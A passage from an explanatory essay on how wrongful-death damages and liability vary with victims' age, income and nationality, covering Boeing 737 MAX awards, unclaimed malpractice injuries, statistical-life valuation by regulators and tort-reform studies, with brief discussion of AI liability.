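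In the Ethiopian Airlines cases, Boeing accepted liability for compensatory damages in November 2021. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois approved the agreement in its *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (2021). Illinois law would govern the amounts for every family that signed, and damages would be assessed on the same terms regardless of a victim's or relative's nationality or residence. According to a Seattle Times report carried by AviationPros, Boeing also promised not to try to send overseas families to their home courts, where damages would be far lower. In return, the families gave up punitive damages and agreed to stop seeking further evidence of Boeing's wrongdoing. All but two families signed.

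Most claims then ended in confidential settlements, but by August 2026 three juries had awarded damages. The first award, in November 2025, went to the family of Shikha Garg, an Indian citizen and United Nations consultant. The family's total was $35.8 million, including interest and a separate agreement with her husband (CBS News, *Family of U.N. consultant killed in Boeing 737 Max crash*). In May 2026, a jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American who worked for a health nonprofit (Yamat, 2026, *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old who died*). In August, the family of Michael Ryan, an Irish engineer for the UN's World Food Programme, won $29 million (BSS, 2026, *US jury awards $29 mn damages to Boeing 737 MAX victim's family*).

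| Victim | How the sum was set | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air passenger | Airline's offer, near the Indonesian legal minimum | $91,600 |
| Lion Air passenger without dependents | Settlement with Boeing | At least $1.2 million |
| Lion Air passenger, married with one to three children | Settlement with Boeing | $2–3 million |
| Shikha Garg, Indian | Chicago jury | $28.45 million |
| Michael Ryan, Irish | Chicago jury | $29 million |
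| Samya Stumo, American | Chicago jury | $49.5 million |

The awards for Garg and Ryan differ by only 2 percent, although average wages in India are far below those in Ireland. One reason is that most of Garg's award was for grief and suffering, so wages in her home country mattered much less. The jury gave $10 million for her family's grief and $10 million for her suffering before the crash, according to Newswav's *Boeing ordered to pay $28 million to Ethiopian Airlines crash victim's family*. Stumo's entire award was noneconomic: $21 million for her suffering, $16.5 million for lost companionship and $12 million for grief.

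Three verdicts can't show whether nationality influenced the jurors. The award for Stumo, an American, was larger, and her jury gave more than twice as much for her suffering as another jury had given for Garg's on the same six-minute flight. But the juries heard different evidence about each woman. Even for one death, the two sides proposed very different amounts. Garg's lawyers had asked for between $80 million and $230 million, and Boeing's had proposed $11.95 million.

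The three cases are also a poor guide to what most families received, because they come from the few families that refused to settle, and all three victims were professionals at international organizations. The confidential settlements for other passengers may vary much more with income and nationality. Rucinski and Damiana list nationality among the factors that can affect crash awards, and their sources expected the Ethiopian Airlines payments to exceed those for Lion Air.

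Part of the gap between the two crashes comes from where the planes came down. The Lion Air plane hit the sea about 18 miles from the Indonesian coast, so the Death on the High Seas Act, an American law from 1920, governed the claims against Boeing. In 2024, a federal appeals court held in *In re Lion Air Flight JT 610 Crash* (FindLaw) that families suing under this act can't have a jury trial or recover damages for what a passenger suffered before death. The court applied the same rule to the deaths of an Indonesian businessman and an Italian entrepreneur. If Stumo's plane had crashed that far out to sea, her family could not have claimed the $21 million for her suffering, even though she was American.

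The evidence fits the view that the court and the applicable law matter more than nationality. The Indian family that reached a Chicago jury received about 24 times the lowest reported Lion Air settlement with Boeing, while the American family received 1.7 times as much as the Indian one. The first ratio compares a verdict with a settlement, so it overstates the effect of the choice of court alone. Nationality still affects who gets to that court. Boeing's promise not to send the cases abroad protected Kenyan and Ethiopian families from a risk of dismissal that Stumo's family largely did not face.

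## Whose deaths and injuries never lead to a payment?

Most people who are injured by careless medical treatment never ask for money. Expected liability depends on both the chance and the size of a payment, so low awards and rare claims compound each other. In the earlier worked example, the award was $1,343,000 for the employed woman's death and $287,000 for the retired woman's. If the chance of a payment is 10 percent for the employed woman and 2 percent for the retired one, the expected liability is $134,300 and $5,740. That is a 23-fold difference, compared with a 4.7-fold difference between the awards.

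Those chances are invented, and the real ones are hard to measure because court files and insurers' records cover only people who made claims. Researchers have to start from injuries and then check which ones led to claims.

### Matching medical records with claims

The best evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals keep records on every patient, including those who never complain. As part of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) took a random sample of 31,429 people who were in New York hospitals in 1984 and matched their medical records with the state's malpractice claims. Negligent care had injured 280 of them, and eight of those patients had filed claims. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, the researchers estimated that 1.5 percent of negligent injuries led to a claim.

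Most of the claims in the sample came from patients whose records showed no negligent injury. New York had 3,570 claims and an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries that year, so the ratio of one claim for every 7.6 injuries overstates how often a negligent injury led to a claim.

New York had unusually high rates of malpractice litigation, so *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) repeated the New York study in two less litigious states. Nurses screened 14,700 hospital records from 1992, and physicians then judged whether treatment had injured the patient and whether it was negligent. Of the 161 negligent injuries they found, 157 led to no claim. The chance of a claim was 2.5 percent, or 3.8 percent if the injury caused significant or major disability, a category that includes death. A claim meant any demand for compensation,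 even if no lawsuit followed.

Patients in the sample filed 18 claims, but only four concerned negligent injuries, and ten concerned patients whom treatment had not injured. An AI system that learned about medical harm from these claims would have missed 97 percent of the negligent injuries.

The percentages are rough because there were so few claims, and the 2.5 percent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 4.9 percent. The figures are also 34 and 42 years old, and claims have become rarer since. *Medical liability claim frequency among U.S. physicians* (Hardiman, 2026) reports that 1.8 percent of American physicians were sued in the year before a 2024 survey. An earlier study, based on one insurer's data, found 7.4 percent a year between 1991 and 2005. If negligent injuries have not fallen as steeply as claims, an even smaller share of them leads to a claim today, but Hardiman's survey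 did not count injuries.

Many claims also fail. Hardiman cites an industry report in which 72 percent of claims closed between 2016 and 2018 ended without a payment, though many of those may have involved no negligence.

### Old, poor and uninsured patients

Burstin, Johnson and colleagues (1993), in *Do the poor sue more?*, found from the New York records that poor and uninsured patients were much less likely to claim than other patients. Some American physicians have believed the opposite, that poor patients are especially likely to sue. The study compared each of 51 patients who had claimed with five who had not, matched by whether they had been injured. Race and sex made no independent difference.

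Studdert and colleagues compared 109 people in Colorado who had not claimed for negligent injuries with 256 people who had claimed. The first group was 60 years old on average, and the second was 41. Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65, insured 58 percent of the first group and 16 percent of the second.

The table shows each group's odds of claiming relative to a comparison group, with the range of plausible values in brackets. Because claims are rare, a value of 0.2 means the group is roughly one fifth as likely to claim as its comparison group. The Colorado figures are the inverse of the published ones, which give the odds of not claiming. Medicaid is public insurance for people with low incomes.

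| Group | New York, 1984 | Colorado, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Old people (75 and over in Colorado) | 0.2 (0.03–0.9) | 0.14 (0.03–0.6) |
| Poor people | 0.2 (0.03–0.8) | 0.5 (0.2–1.3) |
| Uninsured people | 0.1 (0.005–0.9) | 0.5 (0.2–1.4) |
| People with Medicaid | not reported | 0.28 (0.1–0.7) |

Old people claimed less in both studies. The evidence on poor and uninsured people is weaker, because the Colorado ranges include 1, which would mean no difference. Part of the Colorado age gap may also reflect who gets hurt, because many of the people who claimed had probably not suffered a negligent injury, and old people suffer more medical injuries than young ones. The New York study reduces this problem by matching patients on injury, but it included only 51 claims.

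### Why lawyers turn cases away

People without a lawyer bring only 0.1 percent of the malpractice claims that end in a payment, according to *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System* (Shepherd, 2014). Most patients can't afford to pay a lawyer by the hour, so malpractice lawyers work for a contingency fee, which is a share of the award, typically 33 to 40 percent. If the case fails, the lawyer earns nothing and usually must also pay for the expert witnesses and investigation.

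A lawyer therefore has to treat each case as an investment. Let *p* be the chance of winning, *D* the damages, *f* the lawyer's share, *C* the costs of the case and *T* the value of the lawyer's time. If the client repays the costs out of a successful award, the case is worth taking when

*p × f × D > (1 − p) × C + T*.

Suppose the costs are $100,000, the lawyer's time is worth $50,000 and the fee is one third of the damages. With a 95 percent chance of winning, the lawyer can expect to profit only if the damages exceed about $174,000. With a 51 percent chance, the damages have to exceed about $582,000.

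In May 2012, Shepherd emailed a survey to a list of lawyers and received answers from 259 who mainly represented malpractice patients. About 77 percent rejected more than 90 percent of the cases they looked at, and the most common main reason was that the damages were too low. Shepherd also asked for the smallest damages that would lead them to take a case at different chances of winning. The table applies the median answers to the three deaths in the worked example, whose damages include $250,000 for noneconomic loss.

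| Chance of winning | Median minimum | Employed woman ($1,343,000) | Out of work ($523,000) | Retired ($287,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $250,000 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 51% | $500,000 | Accept | Accept | Decline |
| 25% | $1 million | Accept | Decline | Decline |

In each row, the chance of winning multiplied by the minimum comes to about $250,000, so these lawyers seem to want an expected fee of around $80,000 before they take a case. In a state that allows damages only for financial losses, the retired woman's claim would be worth $37,000. More than 98 percent of the lawyers would refuse a claim below $50,000, even if they were almost certain to win. A hospital's expected liability for her death would be close to zero, although the law entitles her family to money.

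Caps on damages can have the same effect. Shepherd gives the example of a patient with $50,000 in economic damages and $500,000 in noneconomic damages. A $250,000 cap cuts the lawyer's fee from $181,500 to $99,000, about what it costs to take an average case to trial. She also describes a study that asked 60 Texas lawyers about three hypothetical clients with disfigured faces and different financial losses, first in 2000 and again in 2006, after the state had introduced its cap. The lawyers became less willing to represent each of them, especially those with small financial losses. Studies of payments, such as the Texas comparison of older and younger patients, miss anyone who could not find a lawyer.

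Shepherd could not calculate a response rate for the survey, and lawyers who were worried about their business may have been more likely to answer. An earlier survey by RAND, a research organization, found much the same, with 53 percent of lawyers refusing cases worth less than $250,000. But the minimums can't be as rigid as the answers suggest. In insurers' data for 1985 to 2010, the median payment for a death was between $100,000 and $150,000, depending on the type of error, so lawyers must have taken many cases that ended well below $250,000. Some of these probably cost little to bring, and in others the lawyer may have expected a larger payment.

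In the same data, the number of payments below $250,000, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than half between the late 1980s and 2010, while the number of larger payments hardly changed. Shepherd infers that people with smaller claims were finding it harder to get a lawyer. This is plausible, but the data don't record who looked for one.

### Sweden and Britain

Lawyers' choices may not be the only reason old people claim less, because many injured patients don't claim even where nobody needs a lawyer. In Sweden, public insurance compensates patients for avoidable injuries without assigning blame, and claiming is free and takes a two-page form. *Patient claims in prosthetic hip infections* (Kasina, Enocson and colleagues, 2018) identified 441 patients whose hip replacements, done between 2005 and 2008, had become infected. Only a quarter of them claimed, although the insurance normally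 covers such infections and accepted 96 percent of the claims it received.

Among patients aged 73 or over, 18 percent claimed, compared with 33 percent of younger patients. Patients with more education claimed slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Swedish law requires hospital staff to tell patients about the insurance, and Kasina and colleagues suspect that staff often don't, perhaps especially with old and frail patients. Lawyers' selection of cases therefore can't explain the whole age gap, and paying old people more would not close it if they never learn that they can claim.

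*Patient-reported harm from NHS treatment or care, or the lack of access* (Crocker, Cromwell and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer British survey of 10,064 people, conducted in 2021 and 2022. Almost 10 percent said the National Health Service had harmed them in the previous three years, either through treatment or because they could not get it. Of these, 17 percent had made a formal complaint and 2.1 percent had claimed compensation. The survey relied on self-reports and did not cover negligence, so its 2.1 percent is not directly comparable with the American rates. In British surveys from 2001 and 2013, just over 10 percent of harmed people had claimed, but those surveys defined harm more narrowly.

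Crocker and colleagues also found that 16.7 percent of people in the lowest social grade reported harm, compared with 5.5 percent in the highest. *Understanding the factors that shape patient choices in bringing a claim*, a review of research on England, found that people may hesitate to claim because the money would come from a health service they value.

### Harms that nobody can trace

Some victims don't claim because they never find out that anyone harmed them. The family of a sick 85-year-old may mistake a fatal overdose for the natural end of her illness. Studdert and colleagues suggest that some old patients have trouble recognizing that treatment has injured them.

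In other cases, people know that someone has caused harm but not whom they harmed, as in the earlier example of cancers caused by pollution. If a factory expected to be sued whenever one of its trucks killed a pedestrian, but to pay nothing for deaths from its pollution, it would have a financial reason to buy safer trucks but none to pollute less, even if cutting pollution would save more lives for the same money.

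Small losses can go unpaid even when they are easy to trace. If a faulty product costs each of 10 million customers $5, the total loss is $50 million, but nobody will sue over $5. American courts allow class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many people, but they work best when everyone's loss is similar and easy to prove.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants liability to play a central role in governing AI, accepts that it can't cover every harm. In *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024), he writes that misinformation or election interference by an AI system is unlikely to lead to a claim. No one could sue a developer for publishing technical details that help its rivals catch up, even if the resulting race makes every company less careful. Victims who win in court may still receive nothing if the developer has no substantial assets in their country. Many governments are also immune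 from such lawsuits, so people injured by a government's AI system may have no claim.

### Disasters too large to pay for

A large enough disaster would leave even valid claims unpaid. In the 2024 AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable" and describes three kinds. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue. A lesser catastrophe could stop the courts from working. A disaster could also leave the courts intact but cost more than the company and its insurers could pay.

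Weil understands that today's insurance policies cover at most about $10 billion. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use, this would pay for 1,000 deaths. Courts usually award less, so the money might cover somewhat more deaths. Weil's proposal assumed that insurers might eventually cover as much as $1 trillion, but he regards the limit as an open question.

Suppose a company could pay at most $100 billion, including its insurance. If its AI system killed 10,000 people, the company could pay $10 million for each death. If the system killed a million people, the company could pay only $100,000 for each, for the same total. The threat of bankruptcy therefore gives the company no more reason to prevent a million deaths than to prevent 10,000.

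In the AXRP interview, Weil gives the example of an AI system that has a 0.01 percent chance of killing a million people and a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. The expected number of deaths is 100 from the smaller disaster and about 8,000 from extinction. A company that could pay $100 billion would have an expected liability of $10 million for the smaller disaster and nothing for extinction. Liability alone would not persuade the company to spend $50 million on a safety measure that removed both risks, even though the measure would prevent an expected loss of about $81 billion at $10 million per life. Weil proposes to fill this gap with punitive damages in smaller, related cases, where someone is still alive to sue and the company has enough money to pay.

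## Which of these differences misstate the harm?

In the earlier worked example, an injurer pays about a fifth as much for a retired woman's death as for an employed woman's. Whether this is a valuation distortion depends on how much harm each death does, and there are several ways to measure that.

### Five measures of harm

The simplest measure counts every death equally. Its main weakness is that it leaves out how long the victim would otherwise have lived. A drug that gave a dying patient one more week would count as much as a car seat that saved a healthy baby.

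Counting years of life lost avoids this problem. The years come from a life table, which uses death rates at each age to calculate how much longer people live on average. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives 41.0 more years for an American aged 40. Its figures for nearby ages imply about 73.5 years for a six-year-old and 10.6 for someone aged 78. Economists often give distant years less weight, which narrows these gaps. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the child's remaining years count as 29.5, the 40-year-old's as 23.4 and the 78-year-old's as 9.0.

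Quality-adjusted life years also account for health. Each year gets a weight, usually between 0 for death and 1 for full health, so ten years at a weight of 0.7 count as seven. If a disabled woman's years have a weight of 0.6, saving her counts for 40 percent less than saving a healthy woman of the same age. Kniesner and Viscusi, in *A Tale of the Tails*, note that the measure has fallen out of favor because it penalizes disabled people in this way.

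A fourth approach is based on what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains the calculation in The New York Review of Books. If 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and each would pay $100 to eliminate it, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This sum is the value of a statistical life. Economists usually infer it from the extra pay workers receive in dangerous jobs, although Sunstein points out that workers may not know the risks they are taking.

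The last measure is the loss to survivors, which includes money, help around the house, companionship and grief, but courts often count only part of this loss.

### Four deaths under each measure

The table compares a child of 6, two women of 40 and a retired woman of 78. Each figure is relative to the employed woman's death, which counts as 1. The financial losses and damages come from the worked example, and the child's family receives only the $250,000 for noneconomic loss.

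| Measure | Child, 6 | Employed, 40 | Out of work, 40 | Retired, 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value per life | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Years of life lost | 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Years of life lost, discounted at 3% | 1.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Quality-adjusted years | 1.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Willingness to pay | 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Survivors' financial loss | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| **Damages** | **0.19** | **1** | **0.39** | **0.21** |

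The quality-adjusted row uses invented average weights of 0.85 for the child, 0.8 for both 40-year-olds and 0.7 for the retired woman. The willingness-to-pay row is rough. Kniesner and Viscusi report a value of about $14 million for workers aged 40 and $9.4 million at 62, the oldest age in their data, so the retired woman's 0.7 is based on the value not falling further after that age. The range for the woman out of work depends on how strongly willingness to pay rises with income. At a quarter of the income, the value is a quarter as large if willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, and half as large if it rises with the square root of income.

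Damages for the child are too low by a factor of about five if every death counts equally, and by almost ten if we count years of life. Such a low payment is justified only if we count nothing but the survivors' financial loss. It isn't justified if we include their grief and lost companionship, since few people would say that parents lose less when a child dies than when an adult relative does.

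Children can't reveal their own willingness to pay, so the table relies on their parents' choices. In some surveys, parents value their children's lives about twice as highly as their own, but Kniesner and Viscusi consider the evidence too mixed to justify a higher value for children. In one analysis of a French survey, parents valued reducing a risk to their child 2.6 times as highly as reducing the same risk to themselves. They valued reducing the risk to other adults in the household 2.5 times as highly, so the result may reflect concern for other people in general. Surveys in Italy and the Czech Republic found higher values for children in road accidents but not for cancer. Even if a child's life is worth no more than an adult's, the damages in the example are far too low.

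For the retired woman, the choice of measure matters much more. Her damages are too low by a factor of almost five if lives count equally, and by a factor of about three if we use willingness to pay. But they are close to correct if we count years of life without discounting, and somewhat too low if we discount those years.

That partial agreement disappears once we include the chance of a claim. In the earlier example, the retired woman's family was also less likely to receive anything, and the expected liability for her death was one twenty-third of that for the employed woman's, while counting years of life would justify about a quarter. Florida's malpractice rule causes an even larger gap when an old widow leaves only adult children, because her family can recover almost nothing for the ten or so years of life she lost.

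The payment for the woman who was out of work is lower because she earned less. This conflicts with equal lives, years of life and quality-adjusted years, which all treat the two 40-year-olds alike. Willingness to pay gives some support for a lower figure, but mainly because she has less money to spend. A person who can't afford a safer car may want to live just as much as one who can.

Awards based on a foreign victim's low wages at home also follow income. If a tourist would have returned to a low-paid job, the award may match her family's financial loss. Other rules that affect foreigners don't match any of the five measures. Washington's old rule could deny a claim because a student's parents lived in Seoul instead of Seattle, although the death was equally bad by every measure in the table and the parents grieved just as much. Dismissing a case in favor of a foreign court can also lower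 the payment even though the loss is the same.

### The case for unequal damages

In his review of *Ultimate Price*, a book by the health economist Howard Friedman, Sunstein makes a strong argument that unequal awards are fair. Friedman objects to basing damages on earnings and thinks the September 11 fund should have valued all lives the same. Sunstein replies that wrongful death damages are meant to restore the survivors, as far as money can, to the position they would have been in if nobody had wronged them.

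In his example, a doctor who survives an accident but misses four months of work can recover four months of a doctor's pay. A construction worker with the same injury receives less money, but this doesn't mean the court considers him less important. If the doctor dies, her family loses many years of her pay instead of four months, and the same reasoning applies.

Equal payments would compensate badly for lost support. A flat award can leave a family far short of the support it has lost, as in the earlier example of a widow with a mortgage. It would also leave relatives who had never received any support better off financially. Sunstein accepts that a society may want to move money from rich people to poor people, but he thinks wrongful death cases are a poor way to do it.

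This is a convincing defense of paying families different amounts when they lose different amounts of income, but it does not justify ignoring losses that survivors have suffered. A cap that removes most of a grieving parent's award makes compensation less accurate, as does a rule that excludes relatives because they are over 25 or live abroad.

### Why the defense does not apply to safety decisions

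Wrongful death damages compensate survivors after a death. When a company or an AI system decides whom to protect, everyone is still alive, and the main thing at stake is the life of the person at risk, which those damages mostly leave out.

Suppose a careless driver kills a man who has no relatives and supports nobody. Compensation for lost support should be zero, because no one has lost any. But it would be absurd for a carmaker to conclude that brakes which would have saved him are worth nothing, because the award, though a correct measure of what his survivors lost, is almost no guide to what he lost.

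The sums also differ in size. Kniesner and Viscusi write that the value of a statistical life tends to be about ten times the present value of a worker's lost earnings. They explain that courts focus on compensation, whereas the statistical value is for decisions about preventing deaths. Sunstein draws the same distinction between courts and regulators. He also agrees with Friedman that some companies give too little weight to deadly risks. Friedman says they do this because they estimate what they might lose in court, though he offers little data on how often companies make such estimates.

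Even if an injurer has to pay for the full harm, the victim's family doesn't have to receive the whole sum. Arlen describes a proposal to let the state keep whatever the injurer pays beyond full compensation.

A defender of unequal damages could argue that they do little harm if even the lowest are large enough to make injurers take care. A careful injurer owes nothing under the negligence rule, and Arlen notes that taking care can therefore be cheaper even when damages are below the full loss. If a precaution costs 4, and expected damages in Porat's two neighborhoods are 15 and 5, a driver saves money by taking the precaution in both.

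This answer works for cheap precautions when courts can reliably tell who was careless. It fails in the poor neighborhood if the precaution costs 10. It also doesn't help when a company must choose whom to protect first. If the company can afford only one safety improvement, it still has a financial reason to make that improvement where damages are higher.

### Why regulators use one value for everyone

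U.S. regulators usually use the value of a statistical life when making safety decisions. The Department of Transportation's current figure is $14.2 million in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026). The Environmental Protection Agency has used about $12.6 million in 2022 dollars.

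Sunstein shows how the value affects decisions with a hypothetical limit on arsenic in drinking water. A strict limit would prevent 30 deaths a year and cost $200 million. A stricter one would prevent 40 deaths and cost $600 million. At $10 million per life, the strict limit produces $300 million in benefits, which exceeds its cost. The stricter limit would cost another $400 million to prevent ten more deaths, or $40 million each, so a regulator would choose the first limit. The ages and incomes of the people who drink the water don't enter the calculation.

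Separate values could be used for different groups, because economists have estimated them. Estimates from wage data are $6.1 million for workers aged 18 and peak at $14.3 million at age 46. Kniesner and Viscusi nevertheless favor a single average in most cases, mainly for fairness. They add that when a rule protects the whole population, the average reflects what people as a group would pay. The evidence is also weakest for children and old people. There is no evidence that the wage curve continues down to small children, which would give them a value close to zero.

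Using an average value of life gives poorer people more protection than their own willingness to pay would justify. *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* reports that the average is 1.9 times the value for a worker at the 10th percentile of income, assuming the value rises in proportion to income. Whether poorer people benefit depends on who pays for the extra safety. Low-paid workers gain if their employer pays for better ventilation, but if a safety rule raises their rent, some might prefer a cheaper apartment with a slightly higher risk.

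Sunstein notes that the statistical value is not meant to include what family and friends lose when someone dies. Wrongful death damages cover some of that loss, but neither figure measures the whole harm.

### The "senior death discount"

In the early 2000s, the EPA departed from valuing all lives equally in an analysis of Clear Skies, the Bush administration's plan to reduce air pollution. An alternative calculation valued people over 70 at $2.3 million each and younger people at $3.7 million, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors*. Opponents called the difference of about 37 percent the "senior death discount".

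The discount had a large effect because most of the people Clear Skies would have saved were old. In one scenario, the plan was expected to prevent 7,900 deaths a year, 6,000 of them among people over 65. Kniesner and Viscusi apply the discount to everyone in this age group, which reduces the estimated benefit for the group from $36.6 billion to $23.1 billion.

The evidence for the discount was weak. It came from a British survey, some of whose estimates were not statistically significant, and incomes, pensions and health insurance differ between Britain and the United States. Old people and environmental groups protested (Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*). In May 2003, EPA administrator Christine Todd Whitman announced that the agency would stop using the discount (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows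 No Respect For Seniors*).

That September, the White House budget office issued Circular A-4, its instructions for judging the costs and benefits of regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* explains that the office rejected varying the value of a statistical life by age, but recommended that agencies consider reporting values per year of life as well.

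Even the rejected discount, which valued an old person's life at 63 percent of a younger adult's, was much smaller than the one in tort damages. In the worked example, an injurer pays 21 percent as much for the retired woman's death as for the employed woman's, or 3 percent if courts count only economic damages.

The EPA later took age into account again in its estimates of the harm from greenhouse gases. It divided its average value of a life by the years a middle-aged person had left, which gave about $326,000 a year, and then multiplied that by each person's remaining years. By this method, a life is worth $24.8 million at birth, $12.6 million at 40 and $2.8 million at 80.

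Kniesner and Viscusi object that the agency should have discounted the remaining years. If *V* is the value of a statistical life, *L* the remaining years and *r* the discount rate, the value of one year is

*rV / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᴸ)*.

If a life with 41 years remaining is worth the transportation department's $14.2 million, one year is worth about $607,000 at a 3 percent discount rate. This is at the low end of Viscusi's latest estimate of $600,000 to $800,000, reported in *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (Solum, 2026). At $607,000 a year, discounted at the same rate, the 78-year-old's life is worth about $5.4 million. Without discounting in either calculation, it would be worth about $3.7 million. Both figures probably understate what old people would pay, because the value of a year appears to rise with age.

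### Lives in poorer countries

The EPA's estimates of climate damage also value lives differently by country. Viscusi reports that its 2022 analysis used the American value for deaths in the United States and adjusted that value for income in other countries. If the adjustment is proportional, a death in a country with a tenth of American income counts a tenth as much. Valuing lives by national income caused a dispute in 1995 at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

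A lower value can make sense when a poor country is spending its own money. A government that spent $14 million to prevent one road death might have saved many more people by spending it on clinics. The argument is much weaker when someone else creates the danger. If a foreign company saves money by polluting more, the people who breathe the pollution don't receive the savings. Their low willingness to pay reflects how little they can afford to pay to avoid the risk, which is a bad reason for the company to impose more of it on them.

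The same objection applies to the woman who was out of work. Her budget may be relevant when she chooses a car for herself, but it is much less relevant to how carefully somebody else's car should avoid her.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the Trump administration revoked a revision of Circular A-4 that would have let US agencies give more weight to benefits for poorer people. Agencies already used an average value of life for everyone before that revision, and the practice didn't depend on it.

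The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) tried to give children a higher value. In 2023, it proposed $23.2 million for a child and $11.6 million for an adult, and it kept a separate value for children in its *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024). According to Kniesner and Viscusi, the commission had already used a doubled value to assess a safety rule for window-covering cords. Even with that value, the rule's estimated costs exceeded its benefits, and a federal court overturned it in 2023.

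The commission withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026, and returned to one value for all ages. It argued in the Federal Register (2026) that the higher value rested on only four surveys, none of them about product safety. It also objected that a person's value would suddenly halve at 18. These are good reasons to doubt the exact ratio of two to one, but they don't support valuing children below adults, as often happens in damages awards.

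The EPA made a more far-reaching change in January 2026, when it stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that cleaner air prevents when it assesses rules on fine particles and ozone (Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026)). The agency considered its earlier estimates too uncertain. Viscusi told Carrier Management (2026) that assigning zero value to expected lives saved was unprecedented and that air pollution rules account for most of the lives saved by recent EPA regulations.

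EPA administrator Lee Zeldin replied that the agency would still consider lives saved when it sets pollution limits, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments*. But a dollar comparison of costs and benefits will now include what power companies spend on cleaner air but not the deaths this spending prevents. If the ages are similar to those in the Clear Skies analysis, about three quarters of those deaths would be among people over 65.

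## Do people and companies already follow liability prices?

The closest evidence on what a liability-minimizing machine would do comes from doctors, drivers and companies whose liability has changed. American states have passed many laws that limit lawsuits or damages, known as tort reform. If injurers follow liability prices, they should take less care after such a law, especially with the people whose awards the law cuts most.

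### Accidental deaths after tort reform

Lower liability could also save lives. If makers of medicines and safety equipment pay less in damages, they can charge less, and more people will buy their products. Doctors may prefer to work where lawsuits are rarer, and people may be more careful if they expect less compensation for an injury.

Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, tried to find out which effect was larger. They used death rates from 1981 to 2000 and left out motor vehicle deaths, because many other laws affect those. They estimated how death rates changed when a state adopted each of eight kinds of reform, compared with states that had not adopted it. They adjusted for income, unemployment, age, alcohol consumption and hospital beds, among other things.

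The table shows the six reforms with statistically significant effects in the main model. The last two concern money a victim receives from other sources, such as health insurance. Courts traditionally ignored this money, but some states now deduct it from the award or let the jury hear about it.

| Reform | Change in death rate | Change after allowing for each state's own trend |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on noneconomic damages | −3.5% | −2.2% |
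| Stricter proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9% |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1% |
| Limits on interest owed before judgment | −4.9% | −1.7% |
| Insurance payments deducted from the award | +4.7% | +3.6% |
| Jury may hear about insurance payments | +2.4% | −1.2% |

Rubin and Shepherd added up the effects in their main model and estimated that the reforms were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths. But accidents may already have been declining in some states before they passed a reform, and the estimate could include some of that decline. When the model includes a separate trend for each state, only the deduction of insurance payments still has a clearly significant effect, and it is associated with more deaths. The evidence for an effect of caps becomes weak, and the effect of product liability limits, which accounted for almost 17,000 of the avoided deaths in the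 main model, disappears.

This check makes the figure of 24,000 unreliable, but it doesn't prove that the reforms did nothing, because state trends can also hide a real effect that builds up slowly. Public Citizen's *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005), from an advocacy group that opposes limits on lawsuits, had already dismissed a draft of the study as "junk science".

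By contrast, Rubin and Shepherd (2006), in *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths*, estimated that the reforms led to about 7,500 more deaths on the roads. One reform they blamed limits joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect full damages from any one of several people at fault. But Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental deaths fell after states changed this rule, and suggested that those who might cause injuries had become more careful.

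Evidence from car insurance is also mixed. No-fault systems limit lawsuits and have a driver's own insurance cover injuries, so careless driving costs the driver less. In a 2015 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Nora Freeman Engstrom writes that some researchers found a marked rise in road deaths after New Zealand and Quebec adopted such systems, while others found no effect in American states.

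None of these totals shows who was protected. *The Demographics of Tort Reform* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2008) comes closer by comparing how malpractice reforms affected different groups, using state data from 1980 to 2000. It found that women, children and old people benefited less from the reforms than men and middle-aged people, and may have been harmed. *Tort Reforms' Winners and Losers* also found that malpractice reforms were associated with higher death rates among women.

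One would expect this pattern if injurers followed liability prices, since earlier studies had found that many reforms reduce compensation most for women, children and old people. But these groups also differ in how much medical care they need and what kinds of accidents they have. State death rates can't show whether a doctor or manufacturer took less care because a particular victim would have received less compensation. The earlier results also came from this kind of data, and they largely vanished once state trends were included.

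### Defensive medicine

Doctors provide clearer evidence that people respond to liability. Defensive medicine means giving or withholding care to avoid a lawsuit instead of to help the patient. A doctor might order a scan she thinks is pointless, because a lawyer could later ask why she hadn't. She might also refuse a risky operation that would probably help. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, call the first form "positive" and the second "negative".

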